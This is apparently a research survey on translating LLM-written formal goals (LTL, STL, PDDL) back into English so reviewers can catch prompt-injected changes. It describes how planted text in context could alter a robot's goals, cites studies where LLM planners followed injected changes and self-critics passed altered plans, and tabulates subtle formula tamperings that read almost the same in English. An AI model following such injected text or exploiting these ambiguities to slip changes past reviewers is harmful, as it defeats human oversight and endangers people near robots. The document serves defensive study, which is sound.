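# Translating Formal Specifications Back into Plain Language So That Reviewers Can Spot Injected Changes

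## From an English request to a formal goal, and where injected text can change it

A back-translation restates a machine-readable goal in English so that a person can check it before a robot, a vehicle or a scheduling program acts on it. In automated planning and control, software computes a course of action from a precise description of the task. A controller produced this way is guaranteed to fulfil the description as written, but few users can read the notation to check that it matches what they meant. Specialists used to write these descriptions, but now large language models (LLMs) often translate a user's English sentence into a formula. The model may misread the sentence and produce a formula that differs from what the user meant. An attacker can also cause a different formula by planting text in the material that the model reads along with the sentence, which is called prompt injection.

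### The pipeline

In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) built a single system that handles every step from an English request to a machine's actions. A person types a request, x, and a forward translator, here an LLM, turns it into a formal goal, φ. A solver then works out how to meet φ in a model of the machine and its surroundings, and the machine acts on the result. The solver here is a program that synthesises a controller, but other applications may use a planner or an optimiser.

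Bayat and colleagues add a check between φ and the solver. An ordinary program translates φ back into English, using a fixed phrase for each logical symbol. (Other tools use a language model for this step.) The reviewer, here the user, reads this back-translation, B(φ), and controller synthesis starts only if they accept it. An LLM adds an explanation, but the approval is based on B(φ) alone. The advantage is that the reviewer never has to read φ, but this also means they won't see anything that B(φ) leaves out.

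Planning systems work the same way. In *LLM+P* (2023), an early example, an LLM writes the planning problem in a formal language and a symbolic planner searches for the plan. The rules of the domain are supplied in advance.

### Three notations

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes sequences of states, called traces. In each state, every basic statement, such as `delivered`, is either true or false. A formula accepts some traces and rejects the rest. LTL has four operators for time. `G p` means that p holds in every state from now on, and `F p` means that p holds in at least one state, now or later. `X p` means that p holds in the next state. `p U q` means that q holds at some point and that p holds in every state until then. Many papers print G as a box and F as a diamond. Formulas are combined with the usual signs for "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). In *Efficient Natural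 Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026), the instruction "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2" becomes `F street_5 ∧ G ¬parking_lot_2`.

Two LTL formulas mean the same thing if they accept exactly the same traces, even if they are written differently. Software such as the Spot library can check this automatically, so researchers can score a translation by testing whether it is equivalent to a reference formula.

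Signal temporal logic (STL) keeps G, F and U but adds time windows to them. It drops X, because a signal in continuous time has no next state. It also replaces the true-or-false statements with comparisons on measured signals, such as "distance to the nearest person is below 1.5 metres". `G[0,600] p` means that p holds at every moment of the next 600 seconds, and `F[0,2] p` means that p holds at some moment in the next two seconds. *ReasonSTL* (2026) says a translator must now get real-valued signals, physical units and numerical thresholds right, as well as the logic. An attacker could change any of those numbers. STL also offers a robustness score, which *T3 Planner* (2025) describes as the degree to which a signal satisfies a formula at a given time.

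In the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a domain file defines the predicates and the actions, each with preconditions and effects. A problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. *LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025) gives the standard definition of a plan as a sequence of applicable actions that ends in a state where all the goal conditions hold. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states this requirement as a test on the terminal state.

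A plain PDDL goal therefore constrains only the final state and can't express "never". Adding `(not (at robot1 cold-room))` to a goal forbids the robot to finish in the cold room but lets it drive through on the way. To ban the visit altogether, the problem's author can use the trajectory constraints of PDDL3, an extension of PDDL in which `(always (not (at robot1 cold-room)))` applies to every state the plan passes through. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) includes prompts that ask LLMs for PDDL3 code when a task comes with an added constraint. The author can instead build the ban into the preconditions of the "move" action, but those are in the domain file, so a reviewer who sees only the goal won't see the ban.

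### A warehouse robot and three tampered goals

Consider a robot that carries crates between loading docks in a warehouse with a cold room, where people sometimes work. The table gives three requests, a correct formal goal for each, and the same goal after an attacker has changed one operator or number.

| Request | Formal goal | Tampered goal |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the crate, and never be in the cold room while someone is in there. | `F delivered ∧ G(occupied → ¬in_cold_room)` | `F delivered ∧ F(occupied → ¬in_cold_room)` |
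| For the next ten minutes, whenever a person is near, stop within two seconds. | `G[0,600](near → F[0,2] stopped)` | `G[0,2](near → F[0,2] stopped)` |
| Finish with crate 1 at dock B and the robot at home. | `(and (at crate1 dock-b) (at robot1 home))` | `(or (at crate1 dock-b) (at robot1 home))` |

In the LTL goal, the part in brackets is true whenever the cold room is empty or the robot is outside it. G requires this in every state, while F requires it in only one, so a robot that starts outside the cold room satisfies the F version in its first state. The robot is then allowed to drive in while people are working there. The crate still arrives, so the outcome of the job doesn't show that the safety rule is missing.

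The tampered STL goal keeps the two-second stopping rule but applies it only to people who are near the robot during the first two seconds. For the remaining 598 seconds, the robot may move past anyone at full speed. It would still pass a quick acceptance test in which a colleague steps in front of it just as it starts.

With "or" in the PDDL goal either half will do. If the robot is already at home, the starting state meets the goal and the shortest plan is to do nothing. If it is elsewhere, it may drive home and leave the crate where it was. (Some planners do not accept "or" in a goal and would stop with an error, which here would be a piece of luck.)

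All three changes loosen the goal. An attacker can also redirect it by replacing `dock-b` with `dock-c`. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a hospital robot whose camera reads a notice that Station 101 has closed and that parcels should go to Station 103. The robot drives there without colliding or speeding, so a safety monitor has nothing to flag, even though nobody authorised the delivery.

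### What the attacker can reach

The attacker in this setting writes to the context, meaning all the text a model reads before it answers. Working systems put a good deal into it:

- **Stored examples and retrieved documents.** The survey by Tantakoun and colleagues covers LLM+P, which places solved problems from the same domain in the prompt, and PlanAID, which retrieves documents while it drafts emergency operation plans.
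- **Domain files.** Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, paste the complete domain file and the list of objects into the prompt ahead of the user's sentence. Anyone who can edit a name or a comment in that file can address the translator.
- **Definitions.** The translator that Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, built receives a glossary in which, for example, p stands for "lane departure detected". A false entry could tie a perfectly well-formed formula to the wrong condition.
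- **Tool outputs and state reports.** Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, planted false descriptions of the surroundings, such as an object's location, in the text that a robot's planner reads.
- **Shared memory.** *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) found that in a simulated team of robots a crafted prompt could spread through the memory they shared, even when each robot made its own call to the LLM.

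In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a model to give misleading names to the actions, predicates and objects of a planning problem, which cut the success of LLM planners by more than 70%. A symbolic solver treats names as arbitrary labels, so the renamed problems stayed just as solvable as before. The experiment tested LLMs that plan, not LLMs that translate goals, but a misleading name could plausibly also sway the forward translator and the human reader without changing the solver's behaviour.

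This threat model assumes that the attacker alters neither the request as the person typed it nor the solver. Liu and colleagues similarly assumed that the user's instruction, the model's parameters and the executor were intact. Domain files make the line between trusted and untrusted parts less clear, because the solver reads them too. An attacker who deletes a precondition from the "move" action changes what the robot may do without changing φ, so no restatement of φ could reveal the change.

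The attack succeeds when φ no longer means what x meant and the reviewer accepts it anyway. If the translator follows the planted text but the reviewer rejects the result, the attack has failed. The change does not have to be physically dangerous. Chepuri and Srivastava study changes of mission that a safety check would let through, and in 240 trials with two fairly small planners, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, the planner followed the injected change 109 times. The robot does not have to complete the altered task either, because the planning stage is what matters for whether a reviewer notices the change. Liu and colleagues scored altered plans and altered outcomes separately, and their method improved on earlier attacks by up to 89% at planning but only up to 44% at execution, since many altered plans failed because objects were missing or the robot could not reach a place.

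There appears to be no published attack on the translation into LTL, STL or PDDL goals. The nearest thing is a test of RoboGuard, a defence presented in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025). RoboGuard has a separate LLM write LTL safety rules from the robot's map of the world and a fixed list of principles, then checks the robot's plans against those rules. Under RoboPAIR, an automated search for prompts that make robots misbehave, harmful behaviour got through 4.3% of the time. The figure rose to 12.8% when the LLM no longer reasoned before writing the formula, and to 25.7% when its sampling was also made more random, so the defence depends heavily on the quality of the formulas. But the survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) points out that RoboGuard keeps its safety context isolated from adversarial input. The results therefore apply to a translator that the attacker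 could not write to, and the forward translator in the pipeline above is not isolated in this way.

### What planted text did to plans in plain English

*PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) provides the most extensive figures for planners whose context the attacker can reach, from 3,479 episodes on nine LLMs. The plans were in ordinary English, without formulas, and no human reviewed them. In each episode a single model filled three roles. As planner it split a goal into steps, as executor it carried them out, and as critic it compared the result with the goal and reported "aligned", "drifted" or "unsafe". The goals were office tasks such as a finance report or a travel plan. Wang did not change the typed goal, but added text to the planner's context, disguised as a routine tool output or document. In one of four variants, that text replaced the user's objective with another.

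For this variant, the reported attack success rate was 0.90 on GPT-5 and 0 on DeepSeek-R1. Wang counts an attack as successful when the critic reports drift or danger, so a score of 0.90 means that the critic flagged nine plans out of ten and accepted one. GPT-5 therefore did rather well if an attack is instead counted as successful when the critic accepts the plan.

On that measure, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B had the worst results, with scores close to zero. Both passed at least 95% of their own attacked plans as aligned. Yet goal replacement had changed the plans by 0.50 for one model and 0.77 for the other, on a scale from 0 (the same steps as without the attack) to 1 (nothing in common). Different steps can serve the same goal, so Wang took the plans that the critic had passed, across all four variants, and asked two LLMs to rate how well they fitted the user's goal. Unattacked plans scored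 1.00, while attacked plans scored 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Llama. One of the two judges was Llama-3.3-70B itself, so the Llama figure is less independent than the paper suggests. DeepSeek-R1 also scored zero, but that was because its plans did not change at all.

Wang argues that self-criticism fails because the critic is built on the same LLM as the planner and inherits its bias. When a different LLM drew up a reference plan for comparison, the check flagged between 71% and 89% of the attacked GPT-4o plans and all of the Llama ones, while self-criticism flagged none. But the comparison was imprecise, since under two of the variants it also flagged every DeepSeek-R1 plan, although those plans had not changed. Wang's explanation is also incomplete, because the critic, as the paper defines it, receives the goal, the plan and the outputs but not the planted text. The experiment therefore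 shows that a model can fail to flag its own altered plans, but it does not test a checker that has read the injection.

### Honest mistakes

A mismatch between request and formal goal does not prove an attack, because translators make such mistakes without any injected text. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, gave GPT-4o 112 requirements from two aerospace systems, with a bare instruction and no examples. It got 49 right. It identified the basic statements with 98.5% recall but was poor at combining them. Under one requirement, the output *will be* set to one of four computations in a certain navigation mode. GPT-4o left out the F operator, so its formula required the output at the instant the mode began. In another, it translated "unless" as a simple "not" and lost the U operator. Both formulas were well formed and contained all the right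 basic statements. Ma and colleagues call such errors "silent failures".

Newer models do better, by an amount that depends heavily on the formulas. On requirements that Bayat and colleagues derived from randomly generated formulas, some of them very deeply nested, Claude Opus 4.7 got 67.7% right and GPT-5.5 62.8%, again without examples. Accuracy fell as the formulas grew. Some of the trouble lay in the English: the researchers had to rewrite 29.3% of the paraphrased sentences, which raised the average score by about nine points. In November 2026 Schön and colleagues reported one run each of two current models on three sets of instructions:

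| Test set | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra (low reasoning effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot errands with places and objects | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| Nested formulas of unfamiliar shape | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Commands for a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% |

The warehouse goals are short and resemble the errands and rover commands more than the nested formulas, so it seems reasonable to expect accidental errors in 3% to 12% of translations. Specialised training does not guarantee a lower rate. Formulas from Quansah and Bonnah's purpose-built system passed basic sanity checks 86% of the time but matched the reference only 28% of the time.

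PDDL goals look easier, perhaps because they describe a single state. Balyo and colleagues tested six LLMs on 90 goals, more than half of them from co-workers with no PDDL experience, and the models handled 92% to 96% correctly. The given domain could not express 45 of the goals, so the models should have declined them, but each model made up a formal goal for two to four of them. A reviewer would then see a goal that the user never asked for, as they would after a successful injection.

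A wrong goal is weak evidence of an attack, because the translator also makes mistakes on its own. Suppose a warehouse issues 1,000 requests, the translator gets 91% of them right without interference, and an attacker alters ten. The reviewer then faces about 100 wrong goals, of which ten are the attacker's. The reviewer is right to reject all of them, but treating each one as a security incident would soon exhaust the staff, so the natural response is to run the translation again. This helps an attacker whose change resembles a common translation error. A missing F or an oversimplified "unless" is about as small as the changes in the warehouse table, and a reviewer who has already seen a few dozen accidental errors of this kind has little reason to investigate the cause of the next one.

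## Tools that show users a formula in English

A reviewer can reject a wrong goal only if the words on the screen differ from what they asked for, so the source of those words matters. Unlike the tool from Bayat and colleagues, most other tools leave the wording to a language model, but they differ in what the model is given. If the model explains the formula while composing it, the user reads what the formula was meant to do, whereas a model that receives only the finished formula describes what the solver will act on. These two descriptions can differ after an injected change, because a model may restate the request faithfully and still write a formula that follows the planted text.

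These tools were designed to deal with honest mistakes, not attacks. Their results show how well users can repair a translator's errors, so conclusions about tampered goals are mostly inference.

### Explanations written along with the formula

*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) lets users correct a linear temporal logic (LTL) formula piece by piece. The user types a sentence, and the tool returns a formula and a list that pairs phrases from the sentence with pieces of the formula. In one example, the phrase "do not hold at the same time" is paired with `¬(g0 ∧ g1)`, where g0 and g1 are two grants of access. The user can edit, delete or add pairs, and the tool then prompts the model with the revised list to get a new formula.

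In the paper's pseudocode, a single model query returns both the pairs and the formula, and the worked examples in the prompt set the order: a prose explanation, then the pairs, then the formula. The pairs are therefore intermediate steps toward the formula, and no component checks them against the finished version. The tool repeats the query (three times in the evaluation) and displays the most common answers. This guards against an error in one run, but planted text that affects one run will probably affect the others too.

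The notes influence the formula but don't fully determine it. Cosler and colleagues took 11 sentences that the model Codex had translated correctly and the model Bloom had not. When they gave Bloom the pairs that Codex had produced, it translated four of the 11 correctly.

In the warehouse example, the list might pair "never" with G while the formula begins with F. A user who compares the two will see the problem, but only if they know what G and F mean. An extra clause is harder to catch because the list contains only phrases from the user's sentence, and none of them corresponds to the attacker's clause. The list also doesn't help when the user's wording is ambiguous. One test sentence was "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." Its writer meant that b should hold now or one step later, but the tool produced a formula that required b exactly two steps later. The phrase "in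 the next two steps" fits either formula equally well.

Five experts wrote 36 sentences for the test that were intended to be hard. Codex translated 16 correctly at first, and 31 were correct after Cosler and colleagues edited the pairs. For example, the first formula for "whenever a holds, b holds as well" required both a and b at all times, and changing one pair to an implication corrected it. Cosler and colleagues knew what each sentence meant, so the result shows that editing pairs is a practical way to repair a known error, but it doesn't show how often a user would notice one.

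Newcomb and Ochoa tried much the same arrangement on newer models in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (August 2026). They used a single prompt to request both the formula and a short explanation that maps phrases of the requirement to parts of the formula. They ran each of six models five times, in separate sessions, on each of 15 requirements from real software documents. About three quarters of the 450 formulas were correct.

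One of the 15 requirements allowed a manual override except under two named conditions, and only five of its 30 formulas were right. A typical wrong one was `G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)`, where a means that an operator has selected automatic mode, e and h are the two conditions, and p means that the override is permitted. If e or h is true, the left side is false, so the implication is true whatever is on the right. The formula therefore permits the override in exactly the cases that the requirement excludes. Newcomb and Ochoa note that such formulas look plausible at first. An explanation of this one would probably sound plausible too, because each phrase of the requirement has a counterpart in the formula and the missing prohibition doesn't belong to any single phrase.

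The most common error, with 32 cases, was logic the model left out. A phrase-by-phrase explanation can expose an omission, but the reader has to check each part of the request against it. Newcomb and Ochoa conclude that the explanations may not be enough for a developer without training in logic. They recommend adding ltl2timeline, a program that draws a formula as a timeline. The drawing depends only on the formula, so it isn't affected by a model's mistaken or manipulated explanation.

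### Small pieces that a program puts together

nl2spec leaves the last step, from the pairs to the complete formula, to the language model. Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel (2024), in *Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models*, gave that step to an ordinary program instead. Their tool, SynthTL, first has an LLM split the English into phrases and assign each phrase a placeholder letter. The LLM then writes a small formula over the letters and repeats the process inside each phrase until there is nothing left to split. The result is a tree. At every node the user checks that the small formula fits its phrase and that the split makes sense, and a program then substitutes the pieces into one another.

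In the cold-room example, the request "deliver the crate, and never be in the cold room while someone is in there" becomes `A ∧ B` at the top of the tree. The phrase for B becomes `G(C → ¬D)`, where C stands for "someone is in there" and D for "be in the cold room". If planted text had changed G to F, the user would see `F(C → ¬D)` beside a phrase that begins with "never". The solver receives only what the program assembles from these nodes, so a user who has checked every node has checked the whole formula. This helps protect against tampering, provided that nobody alters the tree after the check. The user still has to read logic, though only one line at a time.

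The researchers tested SynthTL on the English specifications of three hardware modules from a widely used chip standard, the Arm AMBA AHB bus. The specifications were 268 to 643 words long, and the correct formulas had 351 to 490 symbols. SynthTL produced a correct formula for all three modules with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. nl2spec failed in all six cases, even though the researchers gave it correct pairs. The pieces that a SynthTL user had to inspect averaged 2.4% of the size of the full formula, but there were many of them. For one module, the checker inspected 96 formula pieces, rewrote 18 and corrected 11 of the splits.

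These specifications are far longer than one for a robot errand, so nl2spec's failure on them is weak evidence about short goals. The checker was also an idealised expert who always picked the right option and had a published formula to compare with. As a second safeguard, SynthTL tests the approved formulas against an existing hardware design and flags pieces that don't fit. This doesn't carry over to planning and control, where the solver derives the behaviour from φ itself, so there is no independent design to test against.

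### Structured English and example behaviours

ARTEMIS users don't have to deal with the logic at all. In *Automating Requirements Formalization*, Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) have the LLM translate the request into structured English, a restricted language in which every permitted sentence has one fixed meaning in LTL. One such language is FRETish, whose sentences have up to six fields, including the circumstances in which a rule applies, its trigger, its timing and the required response. An aircraft requirement about sensor limits becomes "while !standby & support & !fail, upon limit, at next point pullup". An ordinary program then turns this sentence into a formula.

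Readers can still misread structured English, even when it is unambiguous to the program. In FRETish, "upon limit" refers to the moment when the limit is first exceeded, and "whenever limit" to every time it is. Few people would guess this from the words alone. So instead of asking users to judge such sentences, ARTEMIS first shows them how it has divided the request into phrases and asks whether anything is missing or invented. It then presents short traces and asks for each one whether the system is allowed to behave that way.

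The tool chooses each trace so that about half of the remaining candidate formulas accept it, so each answer eliminates roughly half of them. For the phrase "shall latch an autopilot pullup", the LLM proposed nine versions, including "immediately", "at next point" and "eventually", and three answers narrowed them to one. Across 218 real requirements, each needed at most 11 traces, compared with up to 93 for LTLTalk, an earlier tool that compares candidates two at a time.

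These figures assume a user who never errs, because a program gave the answers based on an expert's formula. The researchers also added the experts' formulas to the candidates so that a correct one was always present. On its own, the LLM failed to produce an acceptable candidate within 1,000 attempts for 14% of the requirements.

ARTEMIS stops asking the user questions once no trace can separate the remaining candidates. If planted text leads the LLM to write "eventually" in every candidate, no trace can separate them on that point, so the user is never asked about it. The check on the phrases doesn't help, since the phrases come from the request and may be accurate. A user could still catch the injected change by reading the final sentence in structured English, which corresponds to the formula.

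### A loop in which the English comes from the formula alone

Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, came closest to the safeguard described at the start. Their tool, published in September 2026, works with STL and shows the user an English version of the complete formula. Each round t has these steps:

- The tool updates its record of the conversation: h_t = C(h_{t−1}, x_t, φ_{t−1}, B(φ_{t−1})).
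- The forward translator writes a formula from that record: φ_t = F(h_t).
- The back-translator puts the formula into English, B(φ_t), and the user accepts or revises.

C merges the user's latest sentence, x_t, with the record so far. F here names the translator, not the operator "eventually". If the user accepts, the tool returns φ_t. Otherwise the user types a correction, which becomes x_{t+1}. The tool stops if the user has not accepted after ten rounds.

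The back-translator receives only the formula φ_t, not the request, the earlier candidates or the conversation. Ye and Yin chose this rule because a model given the request might describe what the user wanted even when the formula means something else. The rule would also keep text planted in the record away from the back-translator, though they did not test this. Some printed examples suggest that the back-translator received slightly more than the formula. One formula contains the signal `parking_brake`, and the English version has "the spring-applied parking brake", as in the request. The paper probably shortens the signal names for print. But if the back-translator also receives a glossary of signals, an attacker who can edit the glossary can influence the English.

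One of their examples involves the same swap as the cold-room goal. A user asks for a projector blind to stay closed for the next five minutes. The translator, a small model with three billion parameters, writes `F[0,300] blind_closed`, and the back-translation reads "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user objects that it must stay closed throughout. The translator then writes `G[0,300] blind_closed`, which the user accepts.

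#### Acceptance and correctness

Ye and Yin tested seven translators on 500 expert-written requirements for driver assistance, drones, smart homes and automated vehicles. In about a third of these, a formula needed correcting or the requirement lacked necessary detail. The main test involved no human participants. A panel of three language models compared each request with its back-translation and voted, and a simulated user wrote the corrections. A smaller test, on 40 other requirements, used human participants.

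| Forward translator | First formula correct | Accepted by the model panel | Accepted by participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.8% | 7.8% | 3 of 40 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.6% | 48.0% | 20 of 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 76.0% | 25 of 40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.4% | 98.0% | 40 of 40 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 81.4% | 99.0% | 38 of 40 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 89.0% | 99.2% | 37 of 40 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.6% | 99.2% | 39 of 40 |

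The paper calls both percentage columns accuracy, but only the first measures whether formulas match the requirement's meaning. The second is the percentage of sessions in which the panel accepted a formula within ten rounds, correct or not. The rise from about 89% to 99.2% for the strongest models therefore compares the rate of correct formulas with the rate of accepted ones.

The gap between these depends on how often the panel accepts a wrong formula. To measure this, Ye and Yin had domain experts review 634 formulas that the loop had accepted, and the experts confirmed 629 (99.2%). If that rate holds for the strongest translators, about 98.4% of their requirements ended with a correct formula, so most of the improvement is real. In a separate experiment, Ye and Yin replaced the specific corrections with a bare instruction to try again. The 7B model then got 50.0% right instead of 76.0%,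 and Qwen3.8-Max got 89.9% instead of 99.5%, which shows that the improvement came partly from the content of the feedback and not just from the extra attempts.

The audit figure would not hold under attack, because most formulas from a strong translator are right to begin with, so even a careless judge would accept mostly correct ones. For tampered goals, the relevant number is the share of wrong formulas that the judge catches. On 400 cases labeled by experts, the panel accepted 248 of the 249 formulas that matched their requirement and rejected 150 of the 151 that did not. One miss in 151 is a good result, though with a sample of this size the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.7%. In the case the panel missed, it was unclear which parts of the formula an "and" and an "or" grouped together, and an attacker could deliberately choose changes of this kind.

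Ye and Yin also report that single models agreed with the experts only 92.8% and 94.4% of the time when comparing requests directly with STL formulas. This is some evidence that English is easier to compare than notation. But the single models were tested on a different set of 500 cases and had no panel to outvote their errors, so the gap doesn't show how much back-translation contributed.

Two of the accepted formulas in the paper look wrong as printed. One requirement says that hazard lights must start flashing whenever the driver presses a switch or the car places an emergency call. The accepted formula has no outer G, so it applies only at the first instant. (The G may have dropped out in typesetting.)

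In the other example, a drone must reach an altitude band within 40 seconds and then stay there for five minutes. The first candidate, `F[0,40](in_band ∧ G[0,300] in_band)`, is a natural reading of the request. The simulated user rejected it, objecting that the five minutes should not start at time zero, although in this formula they don't. Seven rounds later the panel accepted `¬in_band U[0,40] (in_band ∧ G[0,300] in_band)`. Under the paper's definition of U, the left side must still be true when the right side becomes true. The drone would have to be inside and outside the band at once, so no flight could satisfy the formula. Under the more common definition, which exempts that moment, the formula makes sense. The English version, that the drone stays outside the band "until" it reaches it, is the same under both definitions.

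The back-translator can also get the formula wrong without any interference. One requirement was that a battery should charge whenever solar generation is greater than household demand. The first formula was correct, but the back-translator rendered "greater than" as "not equal to" in all ten rounds, and the simulated user rejected it every time. This error only wasted effort, but the reverse error, with "not equal to" in the formula and "greater than" in the English, would have led the user to approve a wrong goal. Keeping the request away from the back-translator does not prevent such errors.

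#### A less reliable judge

In another experiment, Ye and Yin made the judge accept wrong formulas 10% of the time. For the 7B model, the share of sessions that ended in acceptance rose to 92.0%, while the share of correct formulas fell from 76.0% to 62.5%. For Qwen3.8-Max, the share of correct formulas fell only from 99.5% to 97.4%. Accuracy falls more for weak translators because they present more wrong formulas, which gives the judge more chances to accept one. If a translator never gets the formula right, this judge will accept a wrong one within ten rounds about 65% of the time.

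An injected change could have a similar effect. If the planted text is in the record h, it stays there each round, and the translator may keep producing the altered formula however often the user objects. Real people probably don't err at random like the judge in this experiment. Someone who has spotted a problem once will tend to look for it again, but may also get tired of rejecting the same sentence. A tool could stop after two or three failed corrections and report that they aren't working, which would be useful to know in either case.

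In the smaller test, real participants supplied the 40 requirements, and each was tried with all seven translators, for a total of 280 sessions. Participants accepted a formula in 202 of these, after 730 corrections in all. With the four larger models, they accepted one in 154 of 160 sessions, mostly after one correction or none. Ye and Yin report no expert check of the 202 accepted formulas. The sessions therefore show that people without training in logic can use such a tool and reach a result they are happy with, but not how many of them approved a formula that didn't mean what they intended.

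The same project has produced material that could be used to answer this question. The full collection contains 3,556 requirements, and 402 of its entries are minimal contrastive pairs, in which the requirement stays fixed and the candidate formulas differ in a single aspect of meaning. A careful attacker's change would also alter only one aspect of meaning. Ye and Yin give no separate results for these pairs, for the panel or for people.

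### Planning models in English

Early work on PDDL concerned the domain file. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write PDDL actions from short English descriptions, one action at a time. GPT-4 also had to define each new predicate in English. For example, it defined `(appliance-on ?o)` as true if the small appliance is switched on. An LLM then used these definitions to restate each action in English, so that users who don't know PDDL could check it. If a user pointed out an error, such as a missing effect, the tool passed the comment to GPT-4 as the next turn of the dialogue in which it had written the action. The models corrected this way had 41 actions and more than 400 predicate statements, and a planner used them to solve 48 tasks.

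A restated domain file can show changes that a restated goal leaves out, such as an attacker's deletion of a precondition. The English version of the "move" action, for example, would no longer mention the occupied cold room. The reviewer would still have to notice that omission in a description of many actions.

The definitions are the weak point, because the model that writes the PDDL also writes the glossary on which the English depends, in the same dialogue. Suppose planted text leads the model to define `clear(room)` as "no person is in the room", while the robot's software sets this predicate when the room contains no crates. The reviewer would read that the robot enters only when nobody is there, but the robot would enter a room without crates even if people were inside. This hypothetical attack works even if the PDDL is well formed and the back-translator describes every symbol exactly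 as the glossary defines it.

More recent tools let users state their own goals. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) translates English goals into a version of LTL for finite traces, so that "never bring kids shopping" becomes `G ¬at(kid, store)`. The system's English output mainly concerns conflicts between goals. If a parent can't both cook dinner and take the children to a match, an algorithm identifies which goals clash, and an LLM states the result in English ("You'd need to cancel the sports match"). The paper mentions a dialogue to clear up misunderstandings of the goal itself as a possible extension.

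Such answers could reveal a tampered goal, but they are poor at revealing one that an attacker has weakened, because a weaker goal conflicts with fewer others and the user learns only that everything fits into the afternoon. The system's sample plan might be a better clue if it shows the children in the shop. Fouilhé and colleagues ran a study with lay participants that compared the conversational version with fixed explanation templates. The study measured how well people planned with each, but not whether they noticed a mistranslated goal.

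Other work replaces the reviewer with a model. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) prompts an LLM to compare the request with the generated PDDL and either accept it or list the problems, naming the exact object or condition at fault. When two interpretations are possible, the LLM is instructed to prefer the one that the planner can execute, unless the request clearly rules it out. This is sensible for honest mistakes, because many of them produce a problem that no planner can solve. But all three tampered warehouse goals describe tasks that a robot could carry out, so checking whether a planner can solve them would not reveal the tampering.

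PDDL researchers have also used back-translation to evaluate models without involving users. Tantakoun and colleagues describe an experiment in which an LLM translated known PDDL actions into English and then rebuilt the domain from that text. The experiment tested whether the original and rebuilt domains accept the same action sequences as plans. A difference means that information was lost, but it doesn't show whether this happened in the translation into English or in the translation back to PDDL.

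### The tools compared

The table's second column shows the input to the component that writes the English. For tools that show only the user's own phrases, the column shows the input to the model that selects those phrases.

| Tool | What the model reads | What the user sees | Who decides | Tested with users? | Tampering considered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosler and colleagues: nl2spec | The request and any edited pairs; writes the formula in the same call | Phrases beside pieces of the formula, and the full formula | User | Experts wrote the test sentences; the researchers made the edits | No |
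| Newcomb and Ochoa | The request; writes the formula in the same call | The formula and one or two paragraphs of explanation | Developer | No | No |
| Mendoza and colleagues: SynthTL | The request and related passages from it | Each phrase beside a small formula | User | No, idealised expert | No |
| Mendoza and colleagues: ARTEMIS | The request | Phrases, then example traces | User | No, simulated answers | No |
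| Ye and Yin | The finished formula only | The whole formula in English | Model panel in the main test, participants in the smaller one | Yes, 280 sessions, with no reported check of the accepted formulas | No |
| Guan and colleagues | The PDDL action and the model's own definitions | One action in English | User or domain expert | Manual evaluation of the PDDL | No |
| Fouilhé and colleagues | The computed conflict and the conversation | Answers about conflicting goals | User | Yes, lay participants, on planning | No |

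## Small changes in a formula that read almost the same in English

An attacker who knows that someone will read the back-translation can choose a change that alters what the robot may do but leaves an English sentence that still seems to match the request. This can work even if the back-translator makes no mistake, because ordinary English phrases can be ambiguous. For example, "during the shift" can mean throughout the shift or at some point in it.

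Each row of the tables below gives a goal, a tampered version, a loose sentence that could describe either, an exact sentence that describes only the tampered version, and a separating trace, which is a behaviour that satisfies one goal but not the other.

### Operators and brackets

One row uses an extra operator, W ("weak until"). `p W q` is true if `p U q` is true, or if p holds forever and q never happens.

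| Goal | Tampered goal | Loose English for both | Exact English for the tampered goal | Separating trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `G closed` | `F closed` | The gate is closed during the shift. | The gate is closed at one moment of the shift or more. | The gate is closed at first and open from then on. |
| `G(alarm → F stopped)` | `F(alarm → stopped)` | Eventually, if the alarm sounds, the robot stops. | At one moment or more, the alarm is silent or the robot is stopped. | The alarm is silent, then sounds, and the robot never stops. |
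| `holding U signed` | `holding W signed` | The robot holds the crate until someone signs for it. | The robot holds the crate until someone signs, or for ever if nobody does. | Nobody signs and the robot holds the crate for ever. |
| `GF charging` | `FG charging` | In the long run, the robot is at its charger. | From some moment on, the robot is at its charger and never leaves. | The robot alternates between its charger and the aisles for ever. |
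| `G(near → stopped)` | `G(near ∧ loaded → stopped)` | The robot stops for people nearby. | The robot is stopped whenever someone is near and it has a load. | Someone is near the empty robot, which keeps moving. |
| `G(light ∨ horn)` | `(G light) ∨ horn` | The light is always on or the horn is sounding. | Either the light is on at every moment, or the horn is sounding at the first moment. | The horn sounds at the first moment, then there is neither light nor horn. |

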